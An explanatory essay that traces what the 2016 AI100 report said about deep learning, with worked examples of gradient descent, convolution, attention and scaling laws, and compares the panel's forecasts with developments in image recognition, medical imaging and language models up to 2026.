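# Deep learning in the 2016 AI100 report: what it promised, what limits it saw, and what followed to 2026

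## What the 2016 report said about deep learning

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University project that reviews the state of AI and its effects on society about every five years. It grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that met in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for one study, so Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. A standing committee oversees the work and recruits a new Study Panel of experts for each report. The first panel had seventeen members from universities, companies and research institutes, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired it. Its report, AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came out in September 2016 and was meant for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers.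 Later panels published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021 and *AI Goes Mainstream* in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the third panel answered twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments.

The standing committee had asked the first panel how AI might change life in a typical North American city by 2030, so most of the report covers transport, healthcare, schools and other aspects of city life. The technical discussion takes up six pages in Section I. There the panel ranked the maturing of machine learning first among the causes of AI's recent progress, and credited deep learning with advancing machine learning.

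### How a deep network learns

In machine learning, programmers write a general function with adjustable numbers instead of writing out the rules for a task, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples. In deep learning, the function is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units (hence "deep"). Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products, and then applies a nonlinear step, such as changing a negative sum to zero. Without this last step, many layers could do no more than one, because multiplying by one number and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product. In a network for photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last gives a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog".

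Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and one input, x, and its prediction is wx. If w is 0.5 and x is 2, the prediction is 1. If the right answer is 3, the prediction is off by 2, and a loss defined as the squared error is 4.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w grows. For the squared error (wx − 3)², the gradient is 2(wx − 3)x, which here equals 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. It is negative, so a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent improves w by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from it. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, the prediction rises to 2.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 0.16. A second step takes w to 1.46 and the loss to 0.0064, and further steps approach the exact answer, 1.5. If the step size is too large, w can overshoot. With a step size of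 0.3, the first step would have taken w to 2.9 and raised the loss to 7.84.

A real network has many layers of weights, and most weights affect the output only through later layers. If we add a second weight v, the prediction becomes v times w times x. A change in w now reaches the output through v, so the gradient for w gains a factor of v. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying by such factors and reusing intermediate results, so that one backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. The AI100 report defines backpropagation in much the same way in a footnote to Section I, and adds that it works together with an optimisation method such as gradient descent.

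### End-to-end learning and traditional AI

Backpropagation can pass through a long chain of calculations, so engineers can choose how much of a task the network learns. Someone building a self-driving car might use four separate modules to find the lane markings, estimate the car's position, plan a path and turn the wheel, with people deciding what each module passes to the next. End-to-end learning replaces all four with a single network trained on camera images and the steering movements of human drivers, so nobody has to define a lane marking. However, the network needs enough examples of the whole task, and when the car drifts off the road, the engineer has no intermediate result to inspect.

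The panel used "traditional" AI to mean the methods that dominated the field in its first decades. In these methods, people supply the knowledge by hand. A planning program, for example, receives a list of possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the effects it has, and searches for a sequence that leads from the present state to the goal. A theorem prover applies rules of logic to a set of premises until it reaches the statement to be proved. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on search to choose its moves. A person can follow such a program step by step, and the conclusions that follow by logic from its description of the world are right if that description is right.

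Writing that description is the hard part. AI100's closing history of the field traces the slump of the mid-1980s partly to systems with too little direct access to signals and data from their surroundings, and partly to an overemphasis on true-or-false logic at the expense of uncertainty. The panel gave similar reasons for the more recent decline. Logic and theorem proving were still hard to connect to the real world, and planning rested on assumptions that realistic applications seldom satisfy. Even Bayesian reasoning, which handles uncertainty by calculating with probabilities and had been very popular until recently, seemed to the panel to be going out of favour.

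### What Section I credits to deep learning

Most of Section I is a list of eleven "hot" areas of research. Deep learning comes second, after large-scale machine learning. The others include reinforcement learning, robotics, computer vision, natural language processing, the "Internet of Things" and brain-inspired hardware. The panel warned that it had chosen the areas for the attention they were getting, which might not reflect their importance, and that areas out of fashion were likely to come back.

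In its two-sentence entry on deep learning, the panel mentioned no limits. It first wrote that computer vision had gained the most from researchers' new ability to train convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over an image to pick out local patterns. It then wrote that deep learning was making "significant inroads into other areas of perception" and gave audio, speech and natural language processing as examples.

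The panel classed language as "perception", along with sight and hearing, and did so again in the separate entry on natural language processing. This suits speech recognition, where the task is to turn a sound into the right words. It fits less well with writing an essay or a computer program, and the panel didn't suggest in either entry that networks would soon do such things, although it did see research moving towards systems that could hold a dialogue. In the executive summary, it also described the wider use of deep learning as pattern recognition.

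The panel wrote that deep learning had transformed computer vision more than any other part of AI, and that computers could now classify images better than people on some narrow tasks. Deep learning had also given a "shot in the arm" to reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. The panel attributed the breakthrough in vision to more computing power (especially from graphics chips), large data sets gathered through the internet, and refinements to the algorithms. According to the entry on crowdsourcing, paid workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk had also helped by making it possible to quickly collect large amounts of labelled data, meaning examples to which people have attached the right answer.

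Two of the three causes, computing power and data, could keep growing. The panel came close to making this point in its entry on large-scale machine learning, but it treated scale there as a problem of how to build efficient algorithms that need to read an enormous data set only once, or only in part. It did not estimate what much larger networks might be able to do.

### Where the panel saw limits

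The broadest limit in AI100 appears in the executive summary. The panel wrote that AI systems were "highly tailored to particular tasks", that each application typically took years of specialised research, and that it had found no sign of a "general purpose" AI. This described the whole field in 2016, including deep learning. Stone returned to the subject two years later with Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who had chaired the standing committee. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) called general purpose AI "science fiction". They argued that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms, though people are tempted to think that the technology behind a self-driving car should be able to do both. This claim is stronger than the report's because it gives a reason why success at one task should not carry over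 to another.

The panel wrote that deep learning had barely begun to influence robotics, mainly because large labelled data sets are far harder to acquire for robots than for other applications. Reinforcement learning might help to close the gap because it doesn't need labelled data, but the panel noted that a robot learning by trial and error must do so without harming itself or anyone else.

The historical appendix contains a more general caution. The panel acknowledged that it wrote the appendix from the prevailing point of view, which emphasized data-intensive methods, and added that these methods, though important, had not yet proved able to solve everything. A few pages later, the panel argued that building intelligence at any reasonable scale always requires combining many different ideas.

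### The forecasts

These limits describe the situation in 2016, so a later reader can judge only whether they were accurate at the time. The panel also made predictions. It expected the use of AI to grow substantially in "similarly targeted applications", which implies that systems would still be limited to single tasks. It thought people would probably concentrate on what machines do less well, such as complex reasoning and creative expression. It also expected AI to advance gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", though it allowed that a small improvement in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally open the way to a game-changing application.

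The prediction that bears most directly on deep learning is on the last page of Section I, under the heading "Overall trends and the future of AI research". It is easy to miss because AI100's web version of this part of the report, *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, stops just before that heading. After describing how data-driven methods had displaced the traditional ones, the panel wrote that it expected "a reemergence of some of the traditional forms of AI" once researchers had come up against the "inevitable limitations of purely end-to-end deep learning approaches". The preceding paragraph covers the following fifteen years, and this forecast presumably does too. The panel then advised young researchers not to reinvent the wheel and to keep in mind what the field had achieved in its first fifty years.

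The panel did not justify a word as confident as "inevitable." It did not say what the limitations were, which traditional methods would return, or how large a return would count. The word "purely" makes the forecast even looser, because a program that joins a deep network to a search procedure is not purely end-to-end. The panel already knew of one such program, AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. Every mixed system built since then supports the forecast on a generous reading, but on a strict reading only systems that rely heavily on logic, search or planning would count.

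The appendix offers some evidence for a modest reading, because the panel also used "end-to-end" there to describe the opposite camp. It wrote that by the 1990s researchers had come to see "Good Old-Fashioned AI" as inadequate as an "end-to-end approach" to building intelligent systems. There the phrase seems to mean a method that has to do everything in a system by itself. If the panel meant the same thing in Section I, it was predicting only that deep learning would need to be combined with other methods.

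The panel's methods and membership affect how much weight its forecast deserves as expert opinion. Grosz and Stone described a hurried process. The panel brainstormed in online meetings, drafted sections in one intensive day in February 2016 and settled its main messages at a last meeting in July. It deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, which makes the report sober but also tends to exclude the possibility of very fast change. Grosz and Stone conceded that the short schedule had left the panel less varied in geography and field than they would have liked. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the researchers most closely associated with deep learning, were not members. Still, the forecast was not nostalgia for the old approach to AI. One member was the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and the appendix cites a 1990 paper of his for the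 opposing idea that intelligent systems should grow from the ground up.

The second panel had an early chance to check the forecast when it reread the 2016 report and annotated it where a comparison seemed useful. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and Berger, 2021), which summarizes that exercise, concentrated on society and politics. The second panel discussed national security and differences in regulation between countries, whereas the first had covered only North America and left out military uses. The second panel also insisted that many of the harms were no longer hypothetical, while the first had tended to set possible harms beside the better future that "careful deployment" might bring. The summary did not revisit the limits of end-to-end learning or the expected comeback of traditional AI.

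## Image recognition, from ImageNet to medical scans

The panel wrote that deep learning had transformed computer vision, and gave as an example benchmark ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Convolutional networks had dominated the yearly ImageNet contest since 2012, and in 2015 they beat the published human score. The panel was much more cautious about medical scans, where a program has to judge small differences and a mistake can be fatal.

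### How a convolutional network works

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small blocks of weights, over the grid of pixels. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and 1 can slide over a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 9, 9, which is dark on the left and bright on the right. The filter covers two pixels at a time and moves one pixel to the right at each step. At each position, the network multiplies each covered pixel by the matching weight and adds the products. The first position gives −1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, the second gives −1 × 0 + 1 × 9 = 9, and the third gives −1 × 9 + 1 × 9 = 0. The output is 0, 9, 0, and the 9 marks the edge where dark turns to bright.

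The row 9, 9, 0, 0 would give 0, −9, 0. If the nonlinear step then changes negative numbers to zero, this edge disappears, so the network needs another filter, (1, −1), to find edges from bright to dark. Backpropagation adjusts the filters along with all the other weights, so nobody has to choose their values. Each filter needs only two weights, however long the row is. A layer that connected each of the four pixels to each of the three outputs separately would need twelve weights, and it would have to learn what an edge looks like separately for each output.

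Later layers slide their own filters over the outputs of earlier ones. A filter that combines a horizontal edge with a vertical edge responds to corners, and further layers can combine such patterns to detect wheels and then cars. Most networks also shrink the grid between layers, so that each position in the last layers summarises a large part of the picture. This sequence from edges to parts to objects is a simplification, because training only pushes the network towards the right label and many of the patterns it learns have no name.

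### The ImageNet contest

The contest's organisers describe its design in Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each year from 2010, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used them to label test pictures whose answers the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per picture and succeeded if one matched the official label. The organisers allowed several guesses so that a program would not be penalised for also naming another object in the picture, such as a laptop on a desk. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five guesses matched.

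In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and a version trained on extra data reached 15.3%. Chance can't explain a gap of almost ten points on a test set of this size. In most earlier entries, people designed the features to extract from a picture, and a separate program classified them. AlexNet learned every step from pixels to label. By 2014 all the leading teams relied on convolutional networks.

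| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The 2015 ImageNet winner solved a problem with depth. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that simply stacking more layers, which should have helped, made a network less accurate. With a single guess per picture, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the pictures it had trained on, so memorising them wasn't the cause. Gradient descent was failing to find a solution that had to exist, because the deeper network could match the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass on their input unchanged.

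Kaiming He and colleagues added shortcuts that carry the input of a small group of layers around the group and add it to the output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the group now produces F(x) + x. If the input is 5 and the best output is 5.2, for example, the layers have to produce only 0.2. If the best output is 5, they have to produce 0, which they can do by shrinking their weights to zero. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%. The team then trained networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of several networks won the contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the classification contest ended in 2017 because it had served its purpose.

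### Where the human score came from

The 5.1% human error rate that the networks beat came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Their first annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures was 6.8%, so in 2014 the person was still ahead. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of those mistakes occurred because the annotator didn't notice that the right category was on the list.

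*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first error rate below 5.1%, but warned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits the residual network with the first such result, but the residual network came some months later.

The mistakes support that warning. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the first annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's roughly 120 dog breeds, and another 24% to not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet was good at breeds but had trouble with small or thin objects (21% of its errors) and with drawings, toys and statues (6%), neither of which caused the annotator any errors. Another 13% of GoogLeNet's errors involved photographs altered with a colour filter. A contest with fewer dog breeds and more drawings would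 have given a different winner, so "narrowly defined" is a good description of the tasks on which AI100 said computers had beaten people. The panel was less careful in the report's overview, where it left out those two words.

### A fresh set of pictures

Thousands of researchers had tuned their networks on the same ImageNet pictures for years, so high scores might have reflected familiarity with that particular test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, had Mechanical Turk workers check them under nearly the original instructions, and kept 10,000. Every network they tested did worse on the new photographs. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five, a loss equal to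 about five years of progress in the contest.

However, the ranking of the networks hardly changed. For single guesses, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A network that scored 60% on the old pictures would score about 46% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 69%. A gain of 20 points on the old test corresponds to a gain of about 22 on the new one. If the improvement had come only from fitting networks to the old pictures, later networks should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old. Progress on ImageNet was therefore real, though some fitting to the old test could have gone undetected if it affected every network equally.

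Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores to the difficulty of the pictures. For each picture, they asked at least ten workers whether it showed the category, and recorded the share who agreed. That share averaged 73% in the test set described above, close to the 71% for the original pictures. They also made an easier set from the pictures with the highest agreement, which averaged 93%, and the networks scored about two points higher on it than on the original test. Although all of these pictures had correct labels, a fairly small change in which ones were kept could move the scores by 14 points.

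In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues then found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is, so a picture that eight of them approve may have scored well partly by luck. A large pool with many poor candidates will contain many such pictures. The new pictures were therefore harder to recognise than their scores suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues measured agreement again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

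This helps explain the drop, but the networks still don't match people. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people, all co-authors, and tested them on 1,000 pictures from each set. They accepted any correct label, since about a fifth of the pictures had more than one. The extra difficulty of the second set barely affected people, and each person's two scores differed by less than one point. The best network, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, while the best person went from 97.3% to 96.5%.

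The study also weakens the claims of 2015, because all five people did better than that year's networks, by 3 to 9 points. On the 590 categories of objects, excluding dogs and other animals, the best person was right more than 99% of the time on both sets, while the best network scored 95% and 89%. The five people were authors who had worked with ImageNet for months, so they are hardly typical, but they are a better comparison than one annotator.

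### Wrong labels and hard pictures

As scores rose, mistakes in the official labels began to matter more. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected more careful labels for the original pictures and found that recent networks had improved much less than the old labels implied. Networks could raise their scores slightly by fitting the habits of the original labellers. By 2022 the best models were right on about 97% of pictures when any valid label counted. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining supposed mistakes and found that nearly half were correct answers, but people judged another 40% to be obviously wrong.

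Researchers often make a harder test by keeping only the pictures that existing models get wrong. This also keeps mislabelled pictures, because a correct answer to one is counted as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the effect on the test set of Recht and colleagues. Its 36 models averaged 72% accuracy on the whole set, 23% on the pictures kept by one such selection, and 45% on the kept pictures whose labels a separate check had confirmed. Wrong labels had made the models look much worse than they were, but the models still got more than half of the correctly labelled pictures wrong. Because these pictures were chosen for their difficulty, the result does not show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

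Naming the main object in a picture is also only a small part of vision. Newer models accept text and pictures together, so researchers can ask them how things in a picture are arranged. *StateSight* (2026) gave such models spatial puzzles with short, exact answers, such as the label on one of six faces. The largest group of errors came from misreading the picture or reconstructing it wrongly, ahead of errors in later reasoning. The study also gave 60 of the puzzles to thirty adults, and some that were hard for the models were easy for people. The adults were a convenience sample used to check that the puzzles made sense, so their scores don't measure how well people in general would do. The models' errors show that models in 2026 could fail at a visual task before any reasoning began, which fits the panel's decision to confine its claim to narrow tasks.

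### Medical scans

In its section on healthcare, the panel found it surprising at first sight that medical imaging had not had a revolution like the one in photo recognition. Most scans were already digital, hospitals kept them, and large companies had research departments working on medical imaging. The panel explained the delay by noting that recognising whether a picture shows a liver or a kidney is much like naming objects in ImageNet, whereas a radiologist has to decide whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be a tumour.

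The filter (−1, 1) shows one reason this is harder. On a row of 5, 5, 6, 6, which is a faint boundary, it gives 0, 1, 0. On a row of 5, 5, 6, 5, where one pixel is slightly too bright by accident, it gives 0, 1, −1. The first two outputs are the same, so the network has to use more of the surroundings to tell a boundary from noise. GoogLeNet's trouble with small and thin objects is consistent with this difficulty, but its success with dog breeds suggests that a network can learn fine distinctions when it has enough labelled examples.

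Hospitals had the training examples, but researchers could not easily combine them. Most archives had been digital for less than a decade, and health regulations made it hard to pool data across institutions, so the panel thought that only very large organisations such as Kaiser Permanente could tackle the problem. It did see an inexpensive source of labels, because several health systems held millions of scans, each paired with a radiologist's report. Early papers had shown that networks could learn to produce basic findings from such pairs.

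When a disease is rare, most of a program's alarms can be false even if its accuracy is high. Suppose 5 in 1,000 scans show a tumour, and a program is right about 95% of the scans with a tumour and 95% of those without. It will flag nearly all of the 5 tumours, but also about 50 of the 995 healthy scans, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms will be correct. If a doctor reads every scan anyway, the program can still help by moving suspicious ones to the front of the queue. Without a doctor, about 50 healthy people would face further tests or treatment, and occasionally a tumour would be missed. The results on fresh ImageNet pictures are another reason for caution, because scans from a new hospital, with different scanners and patients, may well differ more from the training data than the pictures Recht and colleagues collected.

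The panel wrote that fully automated radiology would "probably not" arrive in the next fifteen years, but that early uses of image recognition, for "triage" or as a second check on a doctor's reading, would likely make imaging faster and more cost-effective. It also thought hospitals had little reason to pay for the software as long as a radiologist had to look at every image.

The fifteen years end in about 2031, so the forecast is still open at the end of 2026. A program that reported one type of scan without a doctor would not refute it, because "fully automated radiology" covers far more than one type of scan. Testing the prediction about triage and second checks requires trials that measure reading time and cost as well as missed disease. Accuracy on stored scans can't settle it, and neither can the number of approved products, since hospitals may not use them. Employment figures are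 also ambiguous, because if software makes each scan quicker and cheaper to read, doctors may order more scans and hospitals could need as many radiologists as before.

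## Language, from speech recognition to large language models

The 2016 panel treated language as a form of perception and wrote mostly about speech and translation. It said language technology was quickly becoming a commodity for widely used languages with large data sets, and that people already spoke a fifth of their mobile Google searches. It also saw research turning to dialogue.

The panel proved right about speech within weeks. In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system got about 6% of the words wrong in recorded telephone calls, roughly the same as professional transcribers. The panel's condition about large data sets also held up. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 680,000 hours of transcribed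 audio and estimated that errors in a language halved with every sixteenfold increase in its training audio. In 2021, the second AI100 panel's chapter on technical progress, *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, still listed good data for languages with fewer speakers as a challenge.

### From recurrent networks to the transformer

In 2016 the leading translation systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a summary of it as a list of numbers, which it updates with each word. Each update depends on the previous one, so the network can't process the words in parallel. This wastes much of the power of graphics chips, which are fast only when they do thousands of multiplications at once.

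Links between distant words are also hard to learn. An early word can affect a late prediction only through every summary in between, and backpropagation sends the correction back along the same path, multiplying it by a factor at each step. If that factor is 0.9, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of the correction is left after 50 steps. Engineers eased the problem with gates that protect parts of the summary from change, but the number of steps still grew with the distance between the words.

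Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary. Their design, the transformer, connects every word directly to every other word. It first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, a token's query describes the information that would help to interpret it, its key describes the information it can supply, and its value is that information. The network combines them with the formula

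attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when one token's query matches the other's key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the weighted average of the values.

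In "the dog slept because it was tired", suppose the scaled scores for "it" are 2 for "dog" and 0 for "slept", ignoring the other words. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 for "dog" and 1/8.39 = 0.12 for "slept". If the two words have values of 10 and 0, the output for "it" is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 0 = 8.8, which is close to the value for "dog" because "dog" has most of the weight.

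Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. In the original transformer d was 64, so a scaled score of 2 corresponds to a raw score of 16. Without the division, "slept" would get a weight of about one in nine million. Small changes to the matrices would then barely alter the output, so the gradient would be close to zero and training would stall.

All the scores come from a few large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics chips, and attention connects any two tokens in one step, however long the text is. But the number of scores grows with the square of the length, so 1,000 tokens require a million scores and 10,000 require a hundred million. Attention ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added information about position to each token. They kept the shortcuts that He and colleagues had introduced for deep image networks. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on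 eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

### Learning from text without labels

Training a network to translate still required pairs of sentences that people had translated, but a network can learn to predict the next word from any text, because the text already contains the answers. A program can turn "the dog slept because it was tired" into a training example with the input "the dog slept because it was" and the answer "tired", and make a similar example for each earlier word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Backpropagation and gradient descent then work just as they do when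 a network is trained on photographs.

This is a form of self-supervised learning, and it meant that the first stage of training, known as pretraining, was no longer limited by the supply of labelled data. ImageNet's organisers had paid workers to label 1.2 million training pictures, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion unlabelled tokens. To predict the next word well, a model also needs a wide range of knowledge, including grammar for almost any sentence and facts for one that begins "the capital of Australia is".

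A pretrained model continues text, so its output isn't necessarily helpful. It may follow a question with five more, because questions often come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, corrected this in three stages. First, about forty contractors wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model was trained on these. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to score answers to match these rankings. If it scores two answers 2 and 1, for example, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers with high scores.

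People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, tuned this way, to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training again relied on human labels, but only tens of thousands of them. An inherent weakness of the method is that the contractors could reward only what looked good to them, which could include persuasive wrong answers.

### Scaling laws

The 2016 panel had discussed scale as a problem of efficient algorithms. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned it into a forecast. They trained many transformers of different sizes and found that, with enough data and training, the loss L followed a power law in the number of weights N:

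L = (c/N)^0.076,

where c is a constant. Ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Similar laws held for data and computing power, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. A laboratory could now estimate from small, cheap runs what a very large one would achieve. The team also advised putting most of any extra computing power into size: for ten times the computing power, a model should have over five times the weights but see only about twice the data.

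Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. From more than 400 training runs they concluded that weights and data should grow in equal proportion, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms measure what the model loses by being too small and by having seen too little. The team tested the formula against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, by training a smaller one, Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computing.

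| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also beat Gopher by more than seven points on a large collection of exam questions. Under the new rule, large models took less computing power to run but needed much more text for training. A laboratory with a hundred times the computing power now needed ten times the data, and the supply of good text is finite.

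### One model, many tasks

The 2016 panel had written that each application of AI took years of focused research and a "careful, unique construction". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave an early sign in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this would stop being true for language. They put a few solved examples of a task into GPT-3's input, followed by a new case, and left the weights unchanged. GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test this way, more than earlier systems that had been trained for the test and also had no documents to consult. It got every two-digit addition right but only about 9% of five-digit ones. Its skills were broad though uneven, and nobody had built a separate system for trivia or arithmetic.

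The panel's claim was a fair description of 2016, but by the early 2020s it had failed for tasks that people can put into words. Pretraining still takes years of research, and a company still has to test a model and connect it to its own records before customers can rely on it. However, thousands of applications now share that research, and the remaining work for each is often closer to weeks than to years. AI100 has also changed its assessment. Grosz and Stone dismissed general purpose AI as science fiction in 2018, but Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the third panel, said that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had become an everyday reality since 2021, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

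### The chips that carried the wave

The panel suggested a larger wave might come once deep networks could run on neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, hardware. An ordinary computer separates its memory from its processor and spends much of its energy moving data between them. Most neuromorphic chips store the weights next to the units that use them, and the units communicate through brief pulses, so a unit uses very little energy when it receives none.

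The larger wave came on other hardware. Vaswani and colleagues used eight Nvidia graphics chips in 2017. Hoffmann and colleagues used Google's tensor processing units, which are built to multiply matrices. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024 on up to 16,000 Nvidia graphics chips. All of these chips keep most of their memory separate from their arithmetic units. They move weights less often by fetching each weight once and using it for many tokens, which the transformer makes easy. Networks that use pulses are also hard to train with gradient descent. A unit either sends a pulse or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and engineers have to replace the gradient with an approximation to find which way to adjust the weight.

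Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine with about 1.15 billion artificial neurons, went to a research laboratory in 2024. The panel had written only that a wave "may" come from such hardware. Rising energy costs could still favour it. The panel was right that dedicated hardware would matter, as Google's tensor processing units show, but it had in mind hardware modelled on the brain.

### What the second panel concluded

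The second AI100 panel published its report after the release of GPT-3 but before that of ChatGPT. The panel acknowledged that several models could write news stories, poems and computer code that often passed for human work, but concluded that they did not show deep understanding of the texts they processed, "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications". As evidence, it noted that models with superhuman scores on question-answering tests had exploited accidental patterns in the tests, and did much worse than people on naturally occurring questions.

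This evidence shows that the scores overstated what the models could do. It doesn't show that the limit was fundamental, because a better model might depend less on accidental patterns. The panel didn't define "deep understanding", so no later result could refute that part of its verdict. The part about usefulness is easier to check, and it looks too pessimistic for some demanding work. Smith reproduces the third panel's takeaways, one of which is that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all of which people had believed to be beyond it. The warning still partly applies to hospitals and courts, because they need to know how often a model fails on their own cases and can't infer that from its success in mathematics.

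### Scaling and its limits in 2026

The third panel's first takeaway concerned scaling. It attributed the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to increases in computing power and data, but judged that this approach was "running into data and compute constraints". It saw the frontier moving towards reasoning and more computation at the time of use. According to Constantin, the panel cited a shortage of new, high-quality data and the cost of computing for frontier models, and expected smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

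Constantin's headline, that scaling is "running out of road", goes further than the takeaway. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, more data always lowers the loss, so a shortage of data doesn't mean that more data would no longer help. Figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) are mixed. Reported model sizes had stayed near a trillion weights for three years, but the leading laboratories had stopped reporting theirs, so the largest models may be missing from the count. Training compute kept rising. Synthetic data might relieve the shortage, but it was still not replacing real data in pretraining.

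The panel warned that its report would "be out of date by the time you read it". Twelve days after publication, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that much of modern AI consists of ways to use one simple process, training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He proposed the loss, also known as log-perplexity, as a common measure for laboratories to use when setting safety limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the figure is the next-token loss averaged over the test data.

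Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that the test data came from OpenAI's internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models gave the right token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

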